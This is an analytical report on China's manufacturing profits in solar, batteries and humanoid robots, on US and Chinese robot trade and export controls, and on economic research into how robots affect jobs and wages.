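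China dominates solar manufacturing, but many of its manufacturers have been losing money. It has about 85% of the capacity in the solar supply chain and 95% of the capacity for wafers, the thin silicon slices that become cells, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026). But panel prices in China have fallen by more than 60% since 2023, according to IEA-PVPS (2026), the agency's solar research programme. 魏 (2026), in *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*, added up the accounts of 22 listed companies in the main chain from silicon to panels. Nineteen lost money in the first nine months of 2026, and the 22 together lost 31.4 billion yuan (about $4.6 billion).

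The table gives some of 魏's figures for individual companies, including a few outside that main chain.

| Company | Main products | Net profit, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tongwei | silicon, cells and panels | −6.8 billion yuan |
| LONGi | wafers and panels | −4.7 billion |
| Jinko Solar | panels | −3.4 billion |
| Daqo | silicon | −2.0 billion |
| Foster | film that seals the cells | +1.1 billion |
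| Hengdian DMEGC | panels, magnets and batteries | +1.3 billion |
| Chint | electrical equipment | +4.2 billion |
| Sungrow | inverters | +4.3 billion from April to September alone |

Some solar companies still made money, but rarely from panels, the product China was famous for. Inverters, which convert a panel's current into the kind the grid uses, and other electrical equipment produced some of the largest profits. The one panel maker in the table that made money got much of it from magnets and batteries. Across all 99 listed solar companies, the profitable ones earned a total of 36.1 billion yuan and the rest lost 37.1 billion.

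The losses led the five largest panel makers to cut their workforce by more than 30% in 2024, and over 40 smaller firms went bankrupt, sold themselves or left the market, according to *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS asks whether this erodes China's lead or entrenches it. Entrenchment seems more likely, since a foreign newcomer would have to compete with panels sold at a loss. China also gets cheap panels, and it installed about 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. It therefore leads in solar sales, use and security of supply, although its manufacturers lose money.

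Battery makers have done better than solar manufacturers. China has about 80% of global supply-chain capacity for lithium-ion batteries, almost as much as in solar, yet its largest producer, CATL, reported a net profit of about 51 billion yuan for 2024. This is probably because batteries are harder to swap. A carmaker designs and certifies a car around a particular cell and can't easily change supplier during the model's life, whereas solar panels are largely interchangeable.

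DJI has done best at holding on to a market. Market researchers usually put its share of world consumer drone sales at 70% or more. It is private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't say how much it earns. But it sells the aircraft, camera and flight software as one product, which makes it difficult for a rival to undercut it by offering a cheaper aircraft alone.

The humanoid industry could come to resemble either solar or drones. About 150 Chinese companies make humanoids, and MERICS describes many of them as burning money in a price war, as in solar. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, has warned of overcapacity. The industry would be more like drones if customers could get a robot's best software only from the company that built its body.

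### What the 16.5% measures

Morgan Stanley's economists expect China's share of the world market to rise from 15% to 16.5% by 2030, with help from humanoids. The 15% figure fits China's share of the world's goods exports, which also include oil, food and minerals. Chelsea Sun (2026) reports it as an export share, while Scott and CnTechPost report it as a share of global manufacturing. It can't be a share of manufacturing output, because China already produces well over a quarter of that.

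Humanoids can account for very little of the increase. World goods exports are roughly $25 trillion a year, so 1.5 percentage points is about $375 billion. Morgan Stanley expects China's entire humanoid market to be worth $15 billion in 2030. Exporting all of those robots would add about 0.06 of a point, or 4% of the increase. Even after a decade of very fast growth, China's exports of solar panels, batteries and other key energy technologies were worth just over $160 billion in 2025 (IEA, *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*, 2026), less than half of $375 billion.

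The forecast probably doesn't depend on humanoids. Dawn's *Dissecting Chinese output*, an article about trade in 2025, gives the same rise from 15% to 16.5% without mentioning robots. A week after the robot report, Morgan Stanley put the 2030 figure at 17% and stressed AI and green-energy exports, according to Caixin Global's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Growth Forecast as Exports Power Uneven Recovery* (2026).

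Robots might still raise China's exports by making its other goods cheaper. MERICS imagines German and Japanese components going into Chinese robots, which build the cars that Germany and Japan used to make best. In that case the benefit would show up in car exports and come more from using the robots than from selling them.

### The argument from chips and software

Others expect robot bodies to become interchangeable, as personal computers did, while the profits go to the companies that supply the "brain". Microsoft and Intel earned far more from the PC than most of the firms that assembled it. Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, compares the H2 Plus, Nvidia's reference design with a Unitree body, to Android, Google's phone software. If the comparison holds, Unitree may earn little from making the body, since few of the many companies that make Android phones earn much.

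MERICS finds that most major Chinese robot companies use Nvidia's products. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first to receive Jetson Thor, Nvidia's newest computer for robots. Unitree teaches its robots complex movements in Nvidia's simulation software, and Galbot used the same family of tools to create a library of simulated hand grasps. Chinese teams are also working on vision-language-action models, but MERICS says they still lack general ones. *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (Cheung, 2025) also describes software and simulation as chokepoints for China.

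Simulation software is hard to take back once a company has installed it, and engineers can write a substitute, but chips have to keep arriving as long as production continues. Jetson modules have so far largely escaped American export controls because they lack the memory speed and the connections between chips needed to train large models. MERICS thinks the controls may extend to the modules as they become more powerful.

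Chinese makers already build simpler robots without American chips, but that would help them little if useful work turns out to need the largest models.

Current figures don't show the money from each robot sold going to the company that supplies its brain. MERICS cites a Chinese news report that put the price of Nvidia's Jetson Thor at 25,000 yuan in 2025. That year Unitree made an average gross profit of about 105,000 yuan per humanoid, about four times the revenue Nvidia would have received per robot even if every one had contained a Thor at that price.

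But few makers earn margins close to Unitree's. Wang said in November that most robotics companies were still losing money (Yicai Global's *Profitability Isn’t Absolute Criterion for Judging Robotic Firms, Unitree Founder Says* (2026)). Unitree's own margins are falling, and they come largely from sales to laboratories.

Unitree, the most profitable maker of robot bodies, is also spending its hardware profits on software, so it evidently doesn't expect to rely on hardware alone. In the first nine months of 2026, its gross profit rose by about 284 million yuan from a year earlier, while its spending on research and sales rose by 327 million, according to Z Finance. Its latest model for controlling robots has 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 2,500 hours of recordings from real robots. Wang calls AI models the company's largest investment in both money and staff (Yicai Global, *Unitree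 Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%*, 2026).

General language models could shift the balance much further toward the companies that supply the models. Computing for the leading model costs $230 an hour on Playground's hardest tests. At that rate, the owner of a $25,000 robot would spend as much on computing as on the robot itself in about 110 hours. The computing cost would have to fall a long way before the robot's maker earned more than the model's supplier.

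Software suppliers can also undercut one another. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Physical Intelligence all make models that control robots, and a customer who can switch between them has little reason to pay a high price. Profits usually go to the part of a product with the fewest substitutes. That is probably the chip now, because the industry has many body makers and several model makers but depends mainly on one company for its most powerful on-board computers.

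### The argument from use

Both of these arguments are about who gets paid for robots. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks national power depends more on how widely a country uses a new technology than on who gets paid for it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries adopt and adapt over decades. He argues that these raise productivity only when they spread through the whole economy, and that their spread depends more on a large pool of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant companies.

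Ding uses Japan as evidence against the factory argument. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many Americans feared that it would overtake the United States, but it didn't. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of his book from the Foundation for American Innovation, Ding's explanation is that the United States had more software engineers and computer scientists, so its companies used computers more widely.

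Japanese companies such as Fanuc and Yaskawa led the robot industry for decades while Japan's economy grew slowly. Japan was also the largest user of industrial robots. For much of the 1980s and 1990s, its factories had about half or more of the world's reported total, partly because Japan counted simpler machines. Japan's experience suggests that neither making nor using robots is enough for strong economic growth.

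A better explanation is that industrial robots were never general-purpose in Ding's sense. Most of them worked in car and electronics plants, a small part of any economy, and they did not help shops, hospitals or building sites. A property crash and an ageing population also held Japan back. Its record therefore shows that a country can lead in both making and using ordinary robots without leading in growth, but not what would happen with robots that could do most manual jobs.

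The buyer can gain far more than the seller if the robots are good enough. The $25,000 robot in the earlier cost example replaces 2,000 hours of human work a year, at a cost of about $12 per hour replaced. An American warehouse that pays workers $30 an hour would save about $36,000 a year, or $107,000 over the robot's three-year life. The robot's maker, at Unitree's 2025 margin, would earn a one-time gross profit of about $16,000.

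Robots save employers less in low-wage countries. MERICS cites a Chinese broker's assumption that a factory worker costs 80,000 yuan a year, which is less than $6 an hour. In the same example, a robot pays for itself only where wages are above about $7.70 an hour, so the Chinese factory would lose money on it. Robots that are faster or need less attention would change that, and subsidies already do for some buyers. Still, for any given robot, employers in rich countries with few workers have the most to gain. If using robots decides who leads, the United States, Germany and Japan could benefit more from Chinese robots than China does, provided they can buy them.

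China's factories have installed more industrial robots in the past five years than those of all other countries combined, so China has many technicians who know how to set them up. Ding concluded in 2024 that the United States was better placed to spread the skills that AI requires. That may well be right for language models, but the relevant skills for robots are those of installers, maintenance staff and production engineers, where his argument may favour China.

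An embargo would do more harm to a country that relies on imported robots than to one that relies on imported solar panels. It would stop new deliveries of either, but panels already installed would go on producing electricity for decades with little upkeep. Robots need spare parts and software updates, and their hands may wear out within a year. A country that only buys robots could therefore enjoy most of the economic gain for years and then lose much of it quickly.

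### Signs to watch

Prices are the easiest sign to follow, because humanoids are already getting cheaper. If makers' gross margins fall towards 20% while Nvidia's hold up, that will support the argument from chips. If one or two makers kept high margins at much higher volumes, as DJI appears to have done, that would support the factory argument. If margins fell at every level of the industry, the gains would be going to users.

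Who leads also depends on whether customers can buy a robot's AI model separately from its body. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, Google DeepMind's model controlled a body made by Apptronik. If such pairings become normal and factories can change models without replacing their robots, body makers will have trouble charging more than their rivals. If each maker requires customers to use its own model, the best robots will be harder to copy.

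Washington tightened its chip export rules again in late 2026, which may directly test Chinese firms' dependence on Nvidia. If Chinese robots improve as fast as Google's or Tesla's in 2027 and 2028, that would suggest Nvidia was useful to Chinese firms but not necessary. If they fall behind at handling objects but still sell in large numbers, that would suggest software matters more than volume.

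The best evidence of how much robots are used will come from counting the work they do instead of the number shipped. AgiBot has proposed a unit called the "Worken" that combines the number of active robots, the hours they work on their own and how efficiently they produce. A company that ships the most robots has an interest in how the unit is defined, so customers' own production records would be more convincing. Z Finance suggests also checking whether customers who bought a first batch of robots buy a second. Since the United States now restricts foreign humanoids, American factories will pay more for robots than factories in countries that still admit Chinese ones. If American factories automate just as fast anyway, the price of robots was not the main obstacle.

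## What governments have done to build or protect robot industries

The United States keeps new foreign robots out through its rules for electronic equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them in the country, and it can't authorise anything on its Covered List. On 28 July 2026 it added mobile robots made abroad to the list. The FCC can't make such additions on its own initiative (FCC, 2026), so it acted on the findings of a group of security agencies that the White House had convened.

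The FCC's Covered List entry covers ground robots that work at a distance from their operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), if they have a sensor, a network connection and software that steers them. This includes humanoids, robot dogs and warehouse vehicles. It also includes robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers that fit the definition, according to the law firm K&L Gates' guide, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Fixed industrial arms, which are most of the robots American factories buy, are exempt. The rule applies regardless of the maker's nationality, and IFR points out that American companies also lose access if they build their robots abroad.

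The agencies based their case partly on real security failures described by K&L Gates. In early 2026 a flaw gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including live camera and microphone feeds and maps of people's homes. An attack reported in September 2025 let an intruder take over Unitree robots and search for others nearby. These are good reasons to inspect a robot's software, but the Covered List sorts robots by where companies build them, so a German robot needs special permission to enter the US market even if it is more secure than an American robot that needs none.

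### What counts as an American robot

A robot counts as foreign if it fails the Buy American test, which the government normally applies to its own purchases. According to *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, the company must manufacture the robot in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. K&L Gates gives 70%, but Sidley cites the regulation itself. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign.

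Some robots built in America would probably miss the 65% threshold for domestic parts. Actuators make up at least 40% of the cost of a typical humanoid's parts, so a company that imported all its actuators would fall short even if it bought everything else at home. If Tesla gets the actuators for Optimus from the Chinese car-parts firms that the press has named as likely suppliers, an Optimus assembled in California would count as foreign. 1X is more likely to meet the threshold because it makes its own motors.

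The test counts the American share of parts by cost, so expensive American parts help a company pass it. Suppose every American part costs 2.2 times as much as its Chinese equivalent, the ratio SemiAnalysis found for a whole robot arm. A company using only Chinese parts could then reach 65% by replacing about 46% of them, by original price, which would raise its parts bill by about 55%. To reach 75%, it would have to replace 58%, and the bill would rise by 69%.

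Only components that go directly into the robot are counted, so an actuator assembled in Texas should pass as American even if its magnets are Chinese. Companies have a reason to move actuator assembly to the United States but little reason to move magnet production, which is the harder gap to close.

Sidley also notes that the test ignores where engineers designed the robot or wrote its software. A Chinese-designed machine could pass if a company built it in Ohio from mostly American parts. The test therefore makes little sense as a defence against spying, though it makes more sense as a way to attract factories.

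### Old models and special permission

Companies can still import and sell any model that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and owners can keep using it. Makers can also send out software updates that protect users, at least until 1 January 2029, but they can't change the hardware. This is a small nuisance for makers of vacuum cleaners, but humanoid makers redesign their robots often, so the models on sale in America will soon be out of date.

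The other option is a conditional approval, which only the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) can grant for mobile robots. Applicants must disclose their owners, their suppliers and the origin of their software. They must also state how many people they will hire in the United States, how many square feet of factory space they will add and how much they will invest, then report their progress every quarter. A company that breaks its promises can lose the approval and the right to apply again. The deadline for applications is 1 January 2028. K&L Gates warns that backlogs followed earlier additions to the list.

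The rule applies only to new models, so there is little evidence yet of its effect. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, expects short-term disruption to Chinese companies' American sales but a "minimal" overall impact, according to Humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*, which cites CNN. Many of the companies already had low expectations of the American market and are looking to Europe. His view fits the shipment figures, since Chinese makers sell most of their humanoids at home. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun are more worried. In *准入式贸易管控*, 蒋, 熊 and 叶 (2026) write that the listing does far more harm than ordinary trade controls to companies that rely on American customers and update their products often. That description probably fits makers of robot vacuum cleaners better than makers of humanoids.

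American researchers could suffer sooner. Companies can import up to 4,000 unauthorised devices for research and development, and the FCC has proposed cutting that limit to 40 for foreign-made robots. If the FCC adopts the cut, many of the laboratories that rely on Unitree machines will have to find another supplier or keep their old robots running.

### Tariffs on hold

Ordinary factory robots fall under a separate investigation. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began examining imports of robots and industrial machinery under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Such investigations can take up to 270 days, according to White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery*, so this one should have ended by May 2026. The White House published the result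 on 28 October in *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026).

Trump accepted the department's finding that these imports "threaten to impair the national security" but imposed no new tariffs. He told the commerce secretary and the trade representative to negotiate with whichever countries they choose and to report back within 180 days, by 26 April 2027. If the talks fail, he could turn to tariffs, quotas, fees or a programme that encourages investment in American production (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*).

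Ash Sharma of Interact Analysis sees the decision as a sign of where policy is going rather than as a robot tariff, according to Yam News' *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). It was the third time in about three months that Trump had chosen talks over tariffs after such an investigation, following those into wind turbines and commercial aircraft. Companies still have to plan for a possible tariff, and a factory that expects one has a reason to buy its robots before April.

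The United States doesn't appear to have adopted a national robotics strategy. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls robotics a next-generation technology. That year, the Association for Advancing Automation asked Congress for a full strategy with tax incentives and a federal robotics office. US measures so far are mostly restrictions, with no comparable programme to help companies build the missing factories.

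### China's plan, its money and its warning

China relies more on money and orders. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan, published in October 2025, name embodied AI (AI that controls physical machines) as one of six future industries that should become new sources of growth. The others include quantum technology and nuclear fusion. In March 2025 the state planning agency announced a venture fund for robotics, AI and other new technologies that it expects to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years. Local governments and private investors have to supply most of that money, so the total is not guaranteed.

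State bodies such as the data-collection centres and State Grid also buy the robots. These purchases may help young companies more than a fund does, because they bring in revenue and give the companies a reason to improve the product.

The Chinese government has done this before with industrial robots. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, told the Section 232 investigation that Beijing invested heavily under its "Made in China 2025" policy and aimed for an output of 100,000 robots. Chinese brands sold almost twice that number at home in 2025. Subsidies were only part of the reason, since China's car and electronics factories were growing quickly and needed robots anyway.

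China doesn't use tariffs to protect its humanoid makers. Its 2026 tariff schedule has a new category for "intelligent bionic robots", with a duty of 0% for most trading partners, according to Pandaily's *China Adds Multiple New Robot Tariff Codes in 2026 Tariff Adjustment* (2025). Foreign humanoids generally cost far more than Chinese ones, so imports are little threat to Chinese makers.

China's planning agency worries that the country has too many humanoid robot companies. In November 2025 its spokeswoman, Li Chao, warned of a bubble. She said China had more than 150 makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and that a flood of near-identical robots could crowd out research. The warning didn't visibly slow the industry, as shipments multiplied in the following months and prices kept falling. Beijing's warnings have limited force because cities and provinces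 run their own funds, and each wants a successful robot company of its own. Solar panels went through the same cycle of local support and excess capacity.

### China's export controls

In April 2025 China also began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. Two of the elements, dysprosium and terbium, help a motor's magnets keep their strength when they get hot. Magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, but recovered over the summer as officials issued licences. Musk blamed the interruption for delays to Optimus. The restrictions also give Beijing something to bargain with. In October 2025 it announced much broader controls, then suspended them for a year about a month later, after Trump and Xi Jinping met.

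China's newest export controls apply to robots directly. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence for legged robots that meet any one of the thresholds below, according to EconoTimes' *China Will Require Export Licenses for Certain Legged Robots Dec. 29* (2026). A wheel-legged robot has wheels at the ends of its legs.

| Feature | Legged robots | Wheel-legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
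| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works in heat or cold | 55°C or above, or below −30°C | same |
| Communications | radio or satellite | same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Robots with one or two legs are exempt from these thresholds unless they can join together into a controlled machine. Companies can therefore still export humanoid hardware freely from China, and the rule mainly affects robot dogs. How many robot dogs it covers depends on how officials interpret "radio". Nearly every modern robot has Wi-Fi, which is a radio link, so a literal reading would cover even small robot dogs.

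The notice also covers joints designed for the controlled robots if a joint's torque (turning force) exceeds both 200 newton-metres and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. Joints for humanoids seem to be outside this category.

The rules on software and know-how are broader because they apply to all legged robots, including humanoids. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) lists operating systems, simulation tools, and systems that collect data and train AI models. The controlled know-how includes the design of arms and dexterous hands, sensing, navigation and the coordination of groups of robots. A Chinese company could sell a humanoid's hand abroad without a licence but might need one to teach a foreign partner how to make it. Basic research on movement control is exempt. It isn't yet clear whether software already installed in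 a humanoid will need its own licence, which may be the most important question in the notice for exporters.

China's commerce ministry says the controlled items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that it will approve export applications that meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The military argument is plausible for an 80-kilogram robot dog with a satellite link but weaker for training software.

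Citi's analysts saw "no immediate impact to China's humanoid robot supply chain" but growing political risk, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). They thought Unitree could be among the hardest hit because it earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad. Its shares fell 8% the next day. China announced the controls about two weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump in Miami, so Beijing may loosen or tighten them depending on what the two agree.

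### South Korea, Japan and the European Union

South Korea has the most concrete targets. Its industry ministry set aside about 700 billion won (roughly $500 million) for 2026 to bring AI into manufacturing, including factory robots. An earlier plan, from December 2023, counts on 3 trillion won of public and private investment by 2030. By then the government wants a million robots at work in the country and Korean suppliers providing 80% of key robot parts, up from 44%.

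Targets of this kind often fail. According to CSET, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2011 that it would install a million robots by 2014, but it had installed only 40,000 by 2016. Korea starts from a much stronger position, with more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country. The target for parts is the more useful of the two, because new suppliers would also help other countries buy robots without Chinese components.

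Japan's main research effort, the Moonshot programme, allotted about $440 million to robotics projects between 2020 and 2025. It aims to develop a robot that more than 90% of people feel comfortable with by 2030, and robots that learn by themselves and work alongside people by 2050. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported a plan to spend about 1 trillion yen (roughly $6.5 billion) over five years on a Japanese AI model that could also control robots. That is much more money, and it would go to software, where Japan is weaker than in gears and motors.

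The European Commission's Apply AI strategy, from October 2025, directs about €1 billion to AI in roughly ten industries, including robotics. Its loosely defined aim for robotics is to bring developers and industrial customers together so that European robots reach factories sooner. The €1 billion is small compared with what Tesla alone plans to invest in 2026, though only part of Tesla's investment is for robots.

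If Chinese makers do concentrate on Europe, its factories will get cheap humanoids that American factories can't buy, and its robot makers will have to compete with them. This is another reason Europe may become the most informative case.

### Time for domestic makers, higher costs for users

Officials who favour protection fear that subsidised Chinese robots will take the market before American makers are large enough to compete, according to TechNews' *機器人成美中科技新戰場* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, whose parent company is South Korea's Hyundai, told reporters that the October proclamation strongly signals support for a domestic supply chain. Boston Dynamics builds its robots in the United States, so it stands to gain from that support.

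The best argument for the American rule is that it applies according to where a robot is made, not who owns its maker. China also gained from foreign robot makers that built factories there and trained local suppliers. Yam News reports that Fanuc, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics have announced investments to expand production in the United States. Most of what they make is fixed arms, which the Covered List leaves out. If the rule draws makers of mobile robots too, American suppliers will have more customers nearby.

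Import restrictions alone can fail to build a domestic industry, as happened with solar panels. The United States has imposed duties on Chinese panels since 2012, but American production stayed small for a decade. It grew quickly only after 2022, when Congress added tax credits for every panel made in the country. The Covered List entry protects the market without any such subsidy.

The cost to users depends on how much more American robots cost. In the earlier example, a $25,000 robot does an hour's worth of human work for about $12. If its price rose by 55%, in line with the parts bill needed to pass the 65% test, the same work would cost just over $15. A warehouse that pays $30 an hour for labor would save about $29,000 a year per robot instead of $36,000, so it would still automate. It would lose more if no American company made a suitable robot, because it would save nothing until one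 did.

Protection also costs more if it makes parts harder to get. CSET told the Section 232 investigation that "there is no one country with a vertically integrated robotics supply chain," meaning that no country makes everything from the parts to the finished robot. The FCC rule still lets companies import individual foreign actuators and use them if they stay below the cost limit, but Section 232 tariffs could also apply to parts. Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the components maker Novanta, worries most about sensors, actuators and precision gears, for which he thinks American suppliers need substantial help. Industrial News' *US launches tariff probes into robotics and machinery imports* predicted that companies would ask for exemptions wherever American alternatives are scarce.

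Tariffs on machinery could slow down the factories they are supposed to encourage. The United States imported about half of its machine tools in 2025, $5.8 billion out of $11.4 billion, according to Michelle Sun's *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (2026). She found no confirmed American company that builds small gear grinders in volume. Makers of the precision reducers used in robot joints need such machines, so a tariff on them would make it more expensive to start producing joints in the United States. The October proclamation allows Trump to avoid this by exempting the machines until someone in the United States builds them.

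## What robots have done to jobs and wages, and what general-purpose ones might do

Import rules affect how many robots a country's employers buy. The effect on workers depends on how much money the robots save and whether there is other work that robots can't do.

### How a robot changes the demand for workers

A robot that takes over a task displaces the people who used to do it, which economists call the displacement effect. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on other things, and employers need more people for the tasks that robots don't do. Economists call this the productivity effect. Employment rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

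Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, build a model in which the productivity effect grows with the cost saving:

cost saving = 1 − (cost of the robot's work ÷ cost of the same work done by a person).

In the earlier cost example, a robot costs $12 per human-equivalent hour. It saves 60% when it replaces a worker paid $30 an hour but only about 11% when it replaces one paid $13.50, although it displaces the same number of people in both cases.

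Suppose wages are a firm's only cost and robots take over the work of 20 of its 100 employees. The firm would have to sell 25% more to keep all 100 employed. If the robots do that work for 60% less, the firm's total costs fall by 12%, and passing the savings on as lower prices might raise sales enough if customers care a lot about price. If the robots save only 11%, total costs fall by about 2%, which almost certainly won't raise sales enough. Robots that are only slightly cheaper than people therefore do workers the least good, and the first humanoids to pay for themselves will probably be only slightly cheaper.

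Over decades, people also move into new kinds of work. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites census research showing that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is the usual answer to fears of mass unemployment, and it has held so far. But a new occupation helps displaced workers only if people do it better or more cheaply than machines. A welding arm could never do the work of a call centre or a nail salon, but a robot able to learn any manual job could compete for new manual jobs as soon as they appeared.

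### The United States

The best-known study of robots and employment, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, covers the United States from 1990 to 2007, when the number of industrial robots rose by about one for every 1,000 workers. The available statistics gave the number of robots added by each industry but not their location, so the researchers estimated each area's exposure from the industries that had employed its people before the robots spread. An area full of car plants, for example, counts as highly exposed. To avoid blaming robots for the troubles of particular American industries, they relied on patterns in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots.

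For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, the share of an area's population in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and average wages fell by 0.77%, compared with an area that had no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Some of the lost jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, and disappeared because local people had less to spend.

Those local figures leave out benefits to the rest of the country, such as cheaper goods. Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model to add these and estimated national losses of about 0.2 percentage points in employment, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and 0.42% in wages. The national figure is less certain than the local one because it depends on assumptions about trade between areas, which remove nearly half of the local loss.

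The local result is fairly robust. The areas exposed to robots weren't already declining between 1970 and 1990, and the losses remain when the car industry, which had 38% of the robots, is treated separately. Other kinds of machinery and computer equipment showed no similar effect. The national effect was small, about one job in 300 over 17 years.

### Germany, Japan and other countries

German factories adopted far more robots than American ones, and total employment didn't fall. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. For each robot, districts lost about 1.7 manufacturing jobs but gained about 2.0 jobs outside manufacturing. Most of the gain was in services sold to businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security.

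The net gain of 0.3 jobs per robot is too small to tell apart from zero. Dauth and colleagues' preferred margin of error runs from about two jobs lost per robot to two and a half gained. Even a loss of two jobs would be much smaller than the comparable American figure of six jobs lost per robot in an area.

Robots affected German workers unequally. People already employed in exposed industries became more likely to stay at the same plant, often in a new and better-paid role. Those who had to leave their employer lost significant income. The largest loss of factory jobs fell on young people, whom manufacturers didn't hire. Many of them started in services instead, and more went to university. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) calls this "occupational closure for a new generation", which stable employment totals can hide.

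Results from other countries vary too. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries and, according to Dauth and colleagues, found higher productivity and no change in total employment, although low-skilled workers lost jobs. In Japan, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found that falling robot prices increased employment, because the industries that bought robots grew. In China, Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang found that employment and hourly earnings fell among workers more exposed to robots, especially the less educated.

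Some of the disagreement arises because some researchers study firms and others study regions. French and Spanish firms that buy robots tend to expand at their competitors' expense, according to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026). If a firm with robots hires ten people while its rivals in the same region lay off 20, a study of the firm finds ten more jobs and a study of the region finds ten fewer. Hiring by firms that buy robots is therefore weak evidence about total employment.

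The rest comes from real differences between countries. Dauth and colleagues found that German job losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions, which suggests that employers facing organised workers retrained them instead of cutting jobs. The service jobs came mainly from robots in car plants, and Germany exports many cars, so lower costs could attract customers worldwide. Acemoglu and Restrepo also attribute Europe's faster adoption of robots largely to its workforce ageing faster than America's, and a robot that takes over from a retiring worker may displace nobody.

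### From one robot per thousand workers to sixty-two

Ten million robots in an American workforce of 160 million would be about 62 for every 1,000 workers. If each robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment rate by 0.2 points, 62 would lower it by about 12 points, and wages would fall by about a quarter. The next table applies several estimates to the same 10 million robots.

| Assumption | Jobs per robot | With 10 million robots |
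|---|---|---|
| US national estimate | −3.3 | 33 million lost |
| German estimate, bottom of the range | −1.9 | 19 million lost |
| Each robot replaces one worker, with no other effect | −1 | 10 million lost |
| German estimate, middle | +0.3 | 3 million gained |
| German estimate, top of the range | +2.5 | 25 million gained |

None of these is a forecast, and extending the US estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot gives an impossible result. Morgan Stanley expects 77.7 million humanoids in the United States by 2050, about 15 million of them in homes. If each of the other 62.7 million eliminated 3.3 jobs, about 207 million jobs would be lost, more than the country has.

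The US figure is probably too high for humanoids. Factory arms work fast and often do the job of several people, while the robot in the earlier cost example, running 4,000 hours a year at half human speed, does the work of one. Falling wages would also slow adoption, since employers buy robots only if they save money. If pay fell by a quarter, a robot that had been 20% cheaper than a worker would become more expensive, and sales would stop well before employment had fallen by 12 points.

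It could also be too low, because single-task arms stayed in factories. German employment held up because service companies hired the people manufacturers no longer needed. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) puts manufacturing at about 7.5% of workers, against roughly 80% in services in some rich countries. If robots could also clean offices and stock shelves, displaced factory workers would compete with them for those jobs. The productivity effect could also be much larger, because customers would save on cleaning and shopping as well as on cars.

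The speed of replacement would make a big difference. If 10 million robots each replaced one worker over 20 years, employers would cut about 500,000 jobs a year, fewer than the number of workers they lay off in an ordinary month. If the same change took three years, they would cut more than three million jobs a year, mostly among people with similar skills in the same towns. The American and German studies cover 17 and 20 years, so they provide little evidence about a change that fast.

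There is no evidence yet on how humanoids themselves affect jobs and wages. A few thousand are in factories and warehouses worldwide, too few for economists to detect any effect.

### Which jobs are exposed

In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) instead studied which jobs robots could do. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and crossing rough ground, and had a language model rate how closely each one matches the 52 human abilities in the US government's database of occupations. They then combined these ratings with the abilities each job needs to give 774 occupations an exposure score.

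In the table below, a score of 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The last column compares each group's median pay with the median for all American workers, based on official wage statistics.

| Job group | Workers (millions) | Exposure to robots | Exposure to language models | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and mining | 6.3 | 1.12 | −1.33 | above |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.4 | 1.07 | −0.96 | below |
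| Transport and moving goods | 9.2 | 1.01 | −0.73 | below |
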